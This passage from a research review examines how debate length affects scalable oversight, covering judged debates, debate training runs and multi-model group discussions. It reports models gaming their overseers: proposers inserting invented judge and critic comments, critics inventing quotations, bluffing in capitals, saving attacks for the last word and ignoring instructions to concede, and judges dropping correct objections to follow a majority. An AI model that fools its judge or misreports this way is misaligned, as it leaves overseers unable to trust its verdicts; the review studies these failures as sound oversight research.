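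| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, each sees the other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

The debaters bet before they saw the opponent's speech from the same round, which could inflate every bet but doesn't easily explain why the bets rose. At the opening, a debater had read only its own speech. By the end, it had read three of its own and two of the opponent's, so it had a more balanced view of the debate, yet its confidence had grown.

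Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% removed the initial overconfidence and the cases in which both sides were very sure. Confidence still rose, but by less, and the last increase, from 55.8% to 57.1%, was not significant.

Debaters' overconfidence matters for the length of debates because several designs, including the stopping rule of Irving and colleagues and the recursive rules of Barnes and colleagues, rely on debaters to recognise when they are losing. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning, so at least one was badly wrong about its chances. If debaters conceded whenever they expected to lose, neither side would have conceded in those debates.

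An honest debater would also need to concede small points to recover from its own mistakes. In the story of the supply ship, if the opponent exposes the careless claim about how far a full tank goes, the best reply is to withdraw it in one sentence and return to the spoiled food. A debater that has grown more confident of winning since the last round may instead use the round to defend the claim, and may make new errors in doing so. The constant-rate formula doesn't allow for one error leading to others. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Prasad and Nguyen's data on confidence don't show it directly.

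Their motions had no correct answer, so a debater's confidence in winning isn't the same as confidence in being right. It could expect to win with an answer it believes is false, or refuse to concede because the rules reward only winning.

Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers regarded this as a bias and reduced it by choosing the most tempting wrong answers and adjusting the prompts. In their instructions, Kenton and colleagues reminded consultants how important it was not to concede.

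These choices make sense for an experiment on judges, since a debate in which the liar gives up doesn't test the judge. But they also prevent a longer debate from ending correctly through a concession. An experimenter could explicitly allow debaters to concede in half of the debates and compare judge accuracy at two, four and six rounds. If accuracy rose with length only when the debaters could concede, the plateau in the fixed-position studies would be partly an effect of the rules.

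### The curves compared

The table shows how each measure changed with debate length. Only the first study tested debates with a judge at more than two lengths.

| Study | Task | Judge | Depths compared | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Hidden stories | GPT-4-Turbo | 1 to 6 rounds | Best after 1 or 2 rounds, then roughly level |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Hidden stories | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1 to 6 rounds | Falls after round 2 |
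| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Hidden stories | Model judges who ask questions | 1 to 6 rounds | Rises |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nine tasks, three with a hidden article | Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 | 1 and 3 rounds | No significant change |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Code and grid puzzles, nothing hidden | Five models, each weaker than its debaters | One critique, and the same followed by two rounds of speeches | Level, with 94% to 99% identical verdicts where debate helped |
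| Prasad and Nguyen | Policy motions with no correct answer | None for this measure; debaters rate their own chances | After each of 3 rounds | Debaters' confidence rises |

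## Debaters optimised to win, with and without extra turns

Most of the models in the fixed-judge comparisons were not trained to win debates. Extra turns may matter more for models that were, because they will find whatever the judge wrongly rewards, and another speech gives the opponent a chance to expose it.

Suppose a proposer writes ten programs for the same problem, and five of them work. The judge scores the working programs between 0.6 and 0.8 and most of the broken ones at 0.3, but gives 0.9 to a broken program with a comment claiming that it has passed every test. A proposer that submits a program at random is right half the time, while one optimised to submit the highest-scoring program is always wrong. Now a critic traces that program on a small input and shows where it fails, so its score drops to 0.2. The highest-scoring program is then one that works, so the optimised proposer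 is always right, while the random one is still right half the time.

For this reason, most of the experiments below measure proposer accuracy, and some find an effect of depth that judge accuracy alone would not show.

### Four pixels or six

The oldest experiment on optimised debaters is a game in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, played on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image, and one names the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke. The judge, a small neural network, sees only the revealed pixels, and the player whose digit it scores higher wins.

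The researchers trained the judge beforehand on images with four or six random pixels showing, then froze it. The players chose each move by searching 10,000 simulated continuations and had full access to the judge, so they came close to optimal play. The honest player had to beat all nine possible lies for an image to count as a win.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
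|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (two rounds) | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 (three rounds) | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Accuracy was higher with a third round under both rules, but the judge also saw two more pixels. Each length had its own judge, and on random pixels the six-pixel judge was 11 points more accurate than the four-pixel judge. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an extra exchange from the effect of extra evidence. Making the liar commit to a digit raised accuracy much more than the third round did, by 25 points with four pixels. The honest player did about three points better when moving second, even with commitment, because the last player to move can respond to everything.

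When other researchers repeated the game in 2026, the players always revealed four small patches of the image, in either two turns of two patches or four turns of one. With a frozen judge, accuracy on handwritten digits differed by no more than about a point between the two versions. When the judge learned from the debates during the experiment, it was almost always more accurate in the two-turn version, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

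### Trained debaters who didn't need the second turn

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions in two turns. The model first learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then debated itself. At each turn, the researchers sampled two versions of its speech and continued the debate from each one to the end. They trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

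Based on ratings from a tournament between successive versions of the model, its estimated win rate against an average version rose from 31% before this training to 67% afterwards. On 433 test questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model that had only learned from transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). This gain came from training the debaters to win, since no part of the training rewarded accuracy.

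The second turn added nothing measurable. The judge was just as accurate in one-turn debates as in two-turn debates. A comparison with several forms of consultancy helps to explain why:

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultancies side by side in one transcript | 75% |
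| A debate, in which each side can respond to the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last came without any reply. Training also made the debaters quote 96% more words from the story, so the judge saw more evidence in every speech. By contrast, 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first by the end of training, so the extra turn gave the judge almost no new evidence from the story.

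The result may not carry over to debates where no text is hidden from the judge. The judge here was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. It may have been able to spot the flaws in a bad argument without help, in which case a rebuttal would have added little.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment tested one, two and three turns in 2026, with stronger debaters and tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. Training a large model is expensive, so the researchers used best-of-N selection instead. They generated many versions of each turn and calculated which ones a debater under pressure to win would choose. They regard a gain under this procedure as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

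For each question, they built a tree in four steps:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, 2,500 in total.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, 50,000 in total.
4. A weaker judge reads each complete exchange and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the probability it gives to the two words together.

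The researchers then worked backwards from the scores, first combining the 20 under each critique into one number, with more weight on the rebuttals that did best for the proposer. They combined the 50 numbers under each solution in the opposite way, with more weight on the most damaging critiques, and compared the 50 solutions on the resulting scores.

The harder a player optimises, the more weight the best versions get. If a proposer draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it keeps the solution ranked k-th from the bottom with probability (k/N)^n − ((k−1)/N)^n. The first term is the chance that no draw ranks higher than this solution, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks lower. In a pool of 50, the chance of keeping the judge's favourite solution is 2% with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The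 chance of keeping one of the judge's five favourites is 10%, 65% and 88% respectively.

Because of this formula, the researchers could raise or lower the pressure on each player separately without generating any new text. They could also tell whether a result came from the existence of a turn or from optimising it. A small invented example shows the difference:

| Solution | Score with no critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average critique | Strongest critique |
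|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

An optimised proposer submits the wrong solution when there is no critique and the correct one when there is an average critique. Choosing the strongest critique widens the gap between the two solutions but doesn't change which one the proposer submits.

### Results in three domains

The researchers ran this on 28 questions. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems from miniF2F-Lean. For the theorems, the proposer had to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, so there was room for improvement.

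| Domain | Proposal only | With a critique added | With a rebuttal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Proposer wins more often but accuracy falls | Wins fall and accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy is higher | Accuracy rises further |
| miniF2F-Lean | Some judge hacking | Wins fall and accuracy rises | Accuracy falls and wins rise |

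The first column shows what happened when the proposer went from taking a single solution to taking the best of twenty. On LiveCodeBench, optimising more against the judge alone made the proposer worse, as with the ten programs above. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal then helped in two of the three domains.

On miniF2F-Lean, however, an added turn lowered accuracy. The proposer also won more often, so the likely cause is judge hacking rather than a mistake by an honest debater. The proposer was instructed to argue in its rebuttal that its proof was correct and never to concede, which may have contributed. A judge that can't run the proof has to guess whether Lean would accept it, and a confident reply might win back its approval for a broken proof. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

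Optimising the critiques and rebuttals made no significant difference to accuracy overall. A critic that was only told to attack did about as well as one whose best attempts the researchers selected. However, the estimates get noisier with stronger selection because they are based on only a handful of critiques, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The effect of stronger critiques also varied by question. They helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the critic could only just find a counterexample, but hurt on one, where even the best critiques didn't include a counterexample that worked.

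One of the five problems is to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single example in the problem statement. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 but described the match as an accident, which left the judge 59% sure that the solution was right. A strong critique gave 4 and rejected the formula, which reduced the judge's score to zero.

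The true answer is 5. The first move always reaches one of the two tips, and getting from there to the other tip takes four more moves on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the formula, but the critique that defeated it also gave a wrong number because of an arithmetic mistake. Under a model in which any mistake by the honest side loses the debate, the honest side would have lost this one.

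Other mistakes by critics did hurt them. To save money, the researchers had turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning, so critics searched for flaws in front of the judge. They would often announce a flaw, realise it wasn't one, and move on to the next. By the time a critic reached a real flaw, the judge had become suspicious of everything it wrote. Errors therefore compounded within a single turn. A critic that can think privately before it writes might avoid this.

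### Is it the turn or the extra computation?

A debate with a critique and a rebuttal contains more text than a proposal alone, and models are often more accurate when they write more before answering. To check whether this explained the results, Arcadia Alignment generated new proposals with a Sonnet model that could think for as many tokens (word fragments) as the longest critique and rebuttal had used together.

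The extra thinking raised accuracy in all three domains, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. Extra thinking did better on miniF2F-Lean, and the researchers suggest that these proofs depend mostly on how long a model can reason in one stretch. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before answering improved the proposal-only results but changed little once there was a critique.

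The token control doesn't account for everything that a critique adds, however. The judge reads each solution once when there is no critique, but with an unoptimised critic the solution's score is the average over 50 readings, each with a different critique. That average could be more reliable even if none of the critiques were especially good, much as a vote among several judges is more reliable than one judge.

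A follow-up analysis posted with the results was designed to separate the effect of averaging over more critiques and rebuttals from the effect of selecting the most damaging ones. Averaging helped a great deal, while selection added very little, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. Some of the apparent benefit of depth may therefore come from asking the judge many times. Giving the judge 50 reworded versions of the proposal, with no critiques or rebuttals, would show how much.

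The researchers list several other limits. Best-of-N selection works on one question at a time, so it can't reveal a trick that a trained model would learn to use on every question. The judge has to answer in a single word to give a usable score, whereas a judge in real training would probably reason first. They also didn't study how much the wording of the debaters' instructions affected the results. The pattern did hold with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions randomly chosen from those Sonnet sometimes got right.

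Cost is the main limit on using this method to study depth. One question takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model and costs around $500. Each additional turn multiplies the number of calls by the number of versions sampled, so a fourth turn with 20 versions would add about a million calls and $9,500 per question at the same price. The method is therefore too expensive for testing debates of five or six turns, where errors would have had more time to accumulate.

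### One, two and three turns in full training

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed frozen throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below this score and soon surpassed it.

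The one-, two- and three-turn versions use the same sequence of proposal, critique and rebuttal as the tree. One model plays both proposer and critic. The proposer's reward is the share of eight independent verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a fourth version, which they trained directly on those answers to serve as a ceiling.

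| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| One turn, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Two turns, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| One turn, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

The critique recovered about 45% of the gap to the ceiling. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that two turns were better than one, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three one-turn runs and four two-turn runs, and only one run used the answer key.

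The difference after the peak matters more in practice. With one turn, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With two turns, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer whose task has no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a training method whose accuracy later falls is risky even if its peak is almost as high.

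The one-turn proposer's main trick was to write remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. In one problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

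The proposer answered 128, the number of possible sets of letters 1 to 7 that could still be waiting. It assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next, but letter 9 may already be done, or it may arrive at any point while the secretary types the others. Each set of k remaining letters therefore allows k + 2 orders, which gives 704 in total. The solution also included invented comments from a judge and a critic who found no errors, and the real judge approved it. An opponent could have refuted the answer with one sentence about letter 9.

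### Three turns help only a weakened judge

In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage for three turns over two, which they attribute to the judge already performing well with two. To test whether a weaker judge would need more help, they turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself.

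With the weakened judge, three turns did better than two, and two did better than one, both in how well the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth and in the proposer's accuracy. With three turns, it nearly matched the ordinary judge's accuracy with two. Its verdicts started out less reliable but got worse at about the same rate, so the rebuttal appears to have made up for part of the judge's weakness. The researchers report this ordering without the statistical comparison they made for the main experiment.

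Khan and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak judge whose accuracy fell after the second round. The two results are compatible because the setups differed. Khan and colleagues' debaters had not trained against the judge, and they wrote up to six rounds about a story the judge could not see. In the training study, debates had at most three turns, nothing was hidden, and the proposer could easily fool the judge in the one-turn version, so an extra turn had more room to improve accuracy.

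Adding turns also slowed training for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. For each problem, the researchers picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it, and updated the model on that turn only. The proposer's solution therefore received about half of the updates with two turns and a third with three. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep training stable with two competing players. Comparing debates after the same number of training steps would be biased against the deeper ones, so the advantage of three turns with the weakened judge is a little more impressive than it looks.

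### Invented quotations and word limits

Neither player learned to argue honestly in the experiments with the weakened judge. In two-turn debates, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and it put these claims in bold or capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were almost all about errors in copying from one line to the next.

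The critic behaved the same way in three-turn debates, and the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, possibly because a rebuttal lets the proposer deny writing the words the critic attributes to it, and even a weak judge can check that against the solution. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative positive sign for extra turns, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

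With the ordinary judge, the critic's objections were more often about steps that the proposer had really skipped. One solution tried to find the smallest possible value of an expression and based its answer on a boundary case. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that this case can't occur, and the judge ruled against the solution. The critic's incentives still overrode its instructions. In some runs it was told to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

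None of this worked without a limit on how much the critic could write. In early experiments with no limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long speeches. The researchers then penalised critiques and rebuttals that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

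A critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error. The limit also complicates the question of depth. Longer turns and extra turns both give debaters more room, but longer turns helped the critic exploit the judge, while a third turn gave the proposer a chance to answer. An experiment could separate the effects of turn length and number of turns by comparing one long speech with several short ones that have the same total number of words.

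In another experiment, the researchers froze the proposer and rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, although a version that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned the task well. The critic could evidently tell which solutions were wrong but struggled to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its first opinion. More turns would help only if the judge changes its verdict in response to the arguments.

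### When the critic speaks last

A concurrent training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also found that debate raised the proposer's accuracy, but judge hacking got worse during training. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they worked on mathematics problems that the model could mostly solve already. The experiment compared a two-turn debate (a proposal and a critique) with a four-turn debate in which the proposer replies and the critic speaks again. With a weak judge, the proposer's final accuracy in both versions was between the accuracy reached by training on the judge alone and by training on the answer key.

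The critic has the last word in both formats, and in the four-turn version it learned to take advantage of this. In its first speech it agreed that the proposal looked correct, which gave the proposer nothing to answer. In its final speech it declared the proposal wrong in strong, emotional language. Both judges rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on, though this happened sooner with the weaker one.

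The extra turns therefore gave the critic a chance to ambush the proposer, whereas the third turn in Kenton and colleagues' study gave the proposer the last word. Whether another turn helps may depend less on the number of turns than on who speaks last, as the pixel game had already suggested. Having both sides submit their final statements at the same time would remove the advantage of speaking last.

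The proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the judge's verdicts got worse. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it approves only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge then assesses 42.5% of the solutions correctly, which is worse than a coin toss. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so the proposer gains by being right.

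The same thing happened when Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to mislead their weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, even after training, and the judge did worse. The proposer still improved about as much as it did with a normally instructed critic.

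## Group discussions among models over several rounds

Group discussion is the other technique called debate, and no model in it has to defend a false answer. Du and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to get more accurate answers. The models first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model reads the others' latest answers and reasons, then answers again. The group picks the final answer by majority vote, or a judge picks it.

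Another round of discussion can correct a mistake or spread it. Suppose five models have read the story of the supply ship. Three say the captain turned back because the food had spoiled, and two say the fuel was low. After reading the others' reasons, one of the two notices that the ship refuelled, and the vote becomes 4–1. But if three of the models had misread the fuel passage, the other two might have given up the right answer instead.

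Debaters in a judged debate usually have to keep their positions, so the judge still hears both sides in later rounds. In a group discussion, everyone may agree after the first exchange, which leaves later rounds with nothing to correct. No model in the group gains by misleading the others, so these experiments can't show whether a longer debate exposes a liar or gives the liar more chances to mislead. They do show how models react to another model's opinion. This matters for AI judges too, because some often skipped their own check after reading a critique.

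### Accuracy from one round to the next

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Two models had to say whether a character's behaviour was acceptable in the country concerned, unacceptable, or neither. Both answered, commented on each other's answer, and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided after reading the exchange. The researchers varied the number of exchanges for one pair of models:

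| Accuracy of | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |

The final decision was most accurate after one round, but accuracy varied little with the number of rounds. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The larger model scored 79.2% on its own, so its ability may have masked much of what happened between the other two.

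Llama was less accurate in the longer discussions, mainly because it sometimes stopped making progress. It did better alone, scoring 65.7% after reflecting on its own answer once and 68.9% after three reflections. Gemma also gained from reflection, but did better still in discussion, even though its partner was weaker.

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) compared group discussion with models revising alone more directly. Groups of three small models answered prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Each model either replied once, revised its own reply over three rounds, or revised it after reading the other models' replies. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

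| Models | Prompts | One reply | Revising alone | Revising with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Llama, Phi | Direct harmful requests | 38.7% | 32.9% | 28.8% |
| Mistral, Llama, Phi | Indirect requests in a dialogue | 7.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 | Direct harmful requests | 44.4% | 37.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 | Indirect requests in a dialogue | 8.1% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

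On the direct requests, revising alone accounted for 5.8 of the first group's 9.9 points of improvement and 7.4 of the second group's 9.7. On the indirect requests, reading the peers' replies mattered more, but the total improvement was only about one point.

Discussion with peers didn't make every model safer. Mistral, the least safe model in the first group, gave unsafe replies 48.5% of the time when revising alone and 37.2% with peers. Llama, the safest, rose from 19.1% to 21.3%. Some replies from Llama and Phi were short and cautious at first and became unsafe as the models responded to the others. This looks like errors spreading between models, although the figures average over all three rounds and don't show when the replies changed. Asad and colleagues also tried up to five rounds and found that three worked best.

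Adding a participant whose only job was to question the others' replies worked better. On the direct requests, it reduced the share of unsafe replies to 21.0% for the first group and 28.9% for the second. This role also makes the discussion more like a judged debate.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, went further in that direction and assigned all the roles. Their system decides whether an attempt to get harmful content out of a model has succeeded. A critic argues that the model's response is unsafe, a defender argues against the critic, and a judge decides. All three are copies of Qwen3-14B. The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels, using a benchmark of 11,100 responses:

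| Maximum rounds | Cohen's kappa | Cost per response (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.047 |

One round brought most of the gain. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after round three to noise and accumulated errors, but they didn't test this explanation. If they used all the responses, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.007, so a fall of 0.011 could be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply because the responses were the same at every discussion length.

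The system stops a debate early if the critic and the defender name the same level of risk or start repeating themselves, and few debates seem to have lasted beyond three rounds. The fourth round added only about a third as much cost as the second, even though the models had a longer transcript to read by then. The last three rows of the table therefore mostly describe the same debates, and any real decline came from the minority that continued, which were probably the hardest to judge.

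### Why early gains could turn into losses

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a group might improve at first and get worse later. In this model, each participant keeps a score for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total score. In each round, it adds points for the answers it has just read and points based on its own critique of the arguments.

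Reading the others' answers doesn't help on average. If every participant has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, then about 60% of the answers they read will be right, and their belief stays at 60%. Only the critique can raise it, by giving the right answer a larger share of its points than the participant's current belief would. Let δ be the difference, measured in points. The expected belief in the right answer after a round is then

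new belief = old belief + δ / (S + C),

where S is the participant's total score before the round and C is the number of points that each round adds. S grows by C every round, so the same critique has less and less effect.

For example, suppose a participant starts with 6 points, half of them on the right answer. Each round adds 5 points for the answers in the group and 1 for the critique, so C is 6. If the critique puts 0.8 of its point on the right answer, δ is 0.3. The first round raises the belief by 2.5 percentage points. If δ stays the same, the second raises it by 1.7 and the third by 1.25. The first ten rounds add about 10 percentage points, and the next ten add only 3. The total gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

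This explains why gains shrink, but not why accuracy falls. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the vote. Voting works best when participants make different mistakes, and participants who have read the same discussion tend to give the same answers. N answers with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five answers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones if the correlation is 0.25, and only 1.1 if it is 0.9.

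Discussion can make each participant more accurate while making the group's majority vote less accurate. Five independent participants who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 68% of the time. If discussion raises each one's accuracy to 66% but also makes them all give the same answer, the vote is right only 66% of the time.

The paper's formal result about voting is weaker than this example. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the vote is wrong, and the limit rises with correlation. But with five participants and two possible answers, the limit is above 100% unless the right answer leads by more than 63 percentage points, so it is often uninformative for groups this small.

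The experiments roughly fit the theory. Groups of five copies of a model discussed competition mathematics problems, and on three of the four tests accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined. On the fourth, a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the standard version of Qwen3-4B fell from 86.9% to 83.1% in the first round. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so small changes in accuracy on them mean little.

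The researchers then trained models to critique better. During training, a model saw two of its own solutions to a problem, often with different answers, and earned a reward if its next answer was right. One round of discussion lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 0.6 points before this training and raised it by 4.9 points afterwards. The effect of a round therefore depends on whether the participants can tell a good argument from a bad one.

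The training didn't help with news summaries. Word overlap with a reference summary fell from 35.8 to 34.5, then 32.8, over two rounds of discussion, and the trained models' scores fell by about as much. The measure only counts shared words, so the discussions may have changed the wording without making the summaries worse.

### Seven judges who agreed after one round

The correlation in this theory is hard to observe directly, but agreement among judges is easy to count. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether 600 programs were correct, and checked the verdicts by running each program on a full set of tests. In round zero, the judges worked separately. In each of the next three rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts from the previous round, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

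Some judges gave replies that the software couldn't read as a verdict, and the study dropped a program as soon as this happened. That left 291 programs with seven verdicts in every round:

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Judges who changed their verdict | Votes split 4–3 | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | – | 10 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 2 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0 | 92.4% |
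| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 92.4% |

The first round accounted for 93% of the rise in agreement. The majority verdict changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in none, so its accuracy barely rose. But individual judges must have become more accurate on average, since most of the dissenters joined a majority that was right. As in the example of the five participants, this barely improved the group's vote.

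One explanation is that judges give in to the majority. In round one, they changed their verdict 276 times on the 323 programs that were still usable. The other judges had split 3–3 in six of these cases, and in 260 of the remaining 270 the judge switched to the majority verdict it had just seen. Only dissenters can switch to the majority verdict, so the figure means that they changed their minds far more often than judges who already agreed with it. This is limited evidence that judges give in to the majority, because dissenters might also have switched after noticing their own mistakes.

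Shu repeated round one under three other conditions. In one, judges saw the other judges' real verdicts without any reasoning. In another, they saw randomly generated verdicts with stock justifications. In the last, they saw nothing from other judges and had to take a careful second look. The results cover the 280 programs that were usable in every condition.

| Condition | Unanimous verdicts | Share of full debate's rise |
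|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments (round zero) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts, stock justifications | 78.2% | 69% |
| Second look, no other judges | 83.6% | 80% |
| Real verdicts, no reasoning | 89.6% | 92% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement came from the models answering a second time. Seeing the real verdicts raised agreement by a further six percentage points, and the full debate added another 4.3 (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). That last gain may not be due to persuasion, because including the reasoning also made the prompt longer and changed its format.

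In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, too, a second look alone accounted for most of the human judges' small gain.

The random verdicts seem to show conformity more clearly, since 89.5% of the changes went toward the random majority, but judges who tended to become more lenient on a second look would also have appeared to follow the majority. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' usual rate, so a clear majority among six of them was for "correct" about 99% of the time. Random verdicts that were "incorrect" half of the time would test conformity better.

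Some judges did give in, including one that had correctly found a bug but dropped its objection because "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Seven contested programs ended with a unanimous wrong verdict. The share of verdicts that models changed ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6, and the models' ranking was almost identical with real and random verdicts.

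### What the group loses when it agrees

Before the discussion, the majority of judges was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. By round three, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Shu concludes that the discussion removed a warning sign, because a developer could have sent the programs with split votes to a person or a test.

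Among the 291 programs, a split vote in round zero was a weak sign that the verdict was wrong. About 176 programs had a split vote, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of the unanimous ones. A developer who checked every split vote would have reviewed 60% of the programs and caught two thirds of the errors. Disagreement was a much stronger sign of error in the full set of 600, where the majority was wrong on 35% of the 4–3 votes and 14.5% of the others. The discussion results leave out most of those close votes because judges often gave unreadable replies about the same programs.

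The study also tested a simple safeguard that replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing a single vote can change the outcome only if the vote is 4–3. Before the discussion, the safeguard corrected the outcome for two programs and spoiled none. In every later round, it changed nothing. Two programs are too few to show how valuable such a check would be, but any single replacement vote has the same limit, so a developer should use it before the models see one another's answers.

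The unreadable replies could also have produced a false gain in accuracy. In round zero, the majority was right about 82.2% of the 600 programs. Only 323 programs remained after round one, and the majority had already been right about 92.0% of those before any discussion. Comparing all 600 programs in round zero with the 323 left in round one would have shown a gain of about ten points, almost all of it because the hard programs had dropped out. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, the unanimity rate among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in the first round.

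## How to tell accumulated error from other causes

Suppose judges are right in 80% of debates after one round and in 74% after five. Errors may have compounded, with the honest debater's mistakes losing 2% of the remaining correct verdicts in each added round. Or the honest debater may have made no mistakes, and the judge may have overlooked a decisive quotation from round one as the transcript grew. Both cases produce the same curve. Better debaters would fix the first problem, while a better judge or a shorter debate would fix the second.

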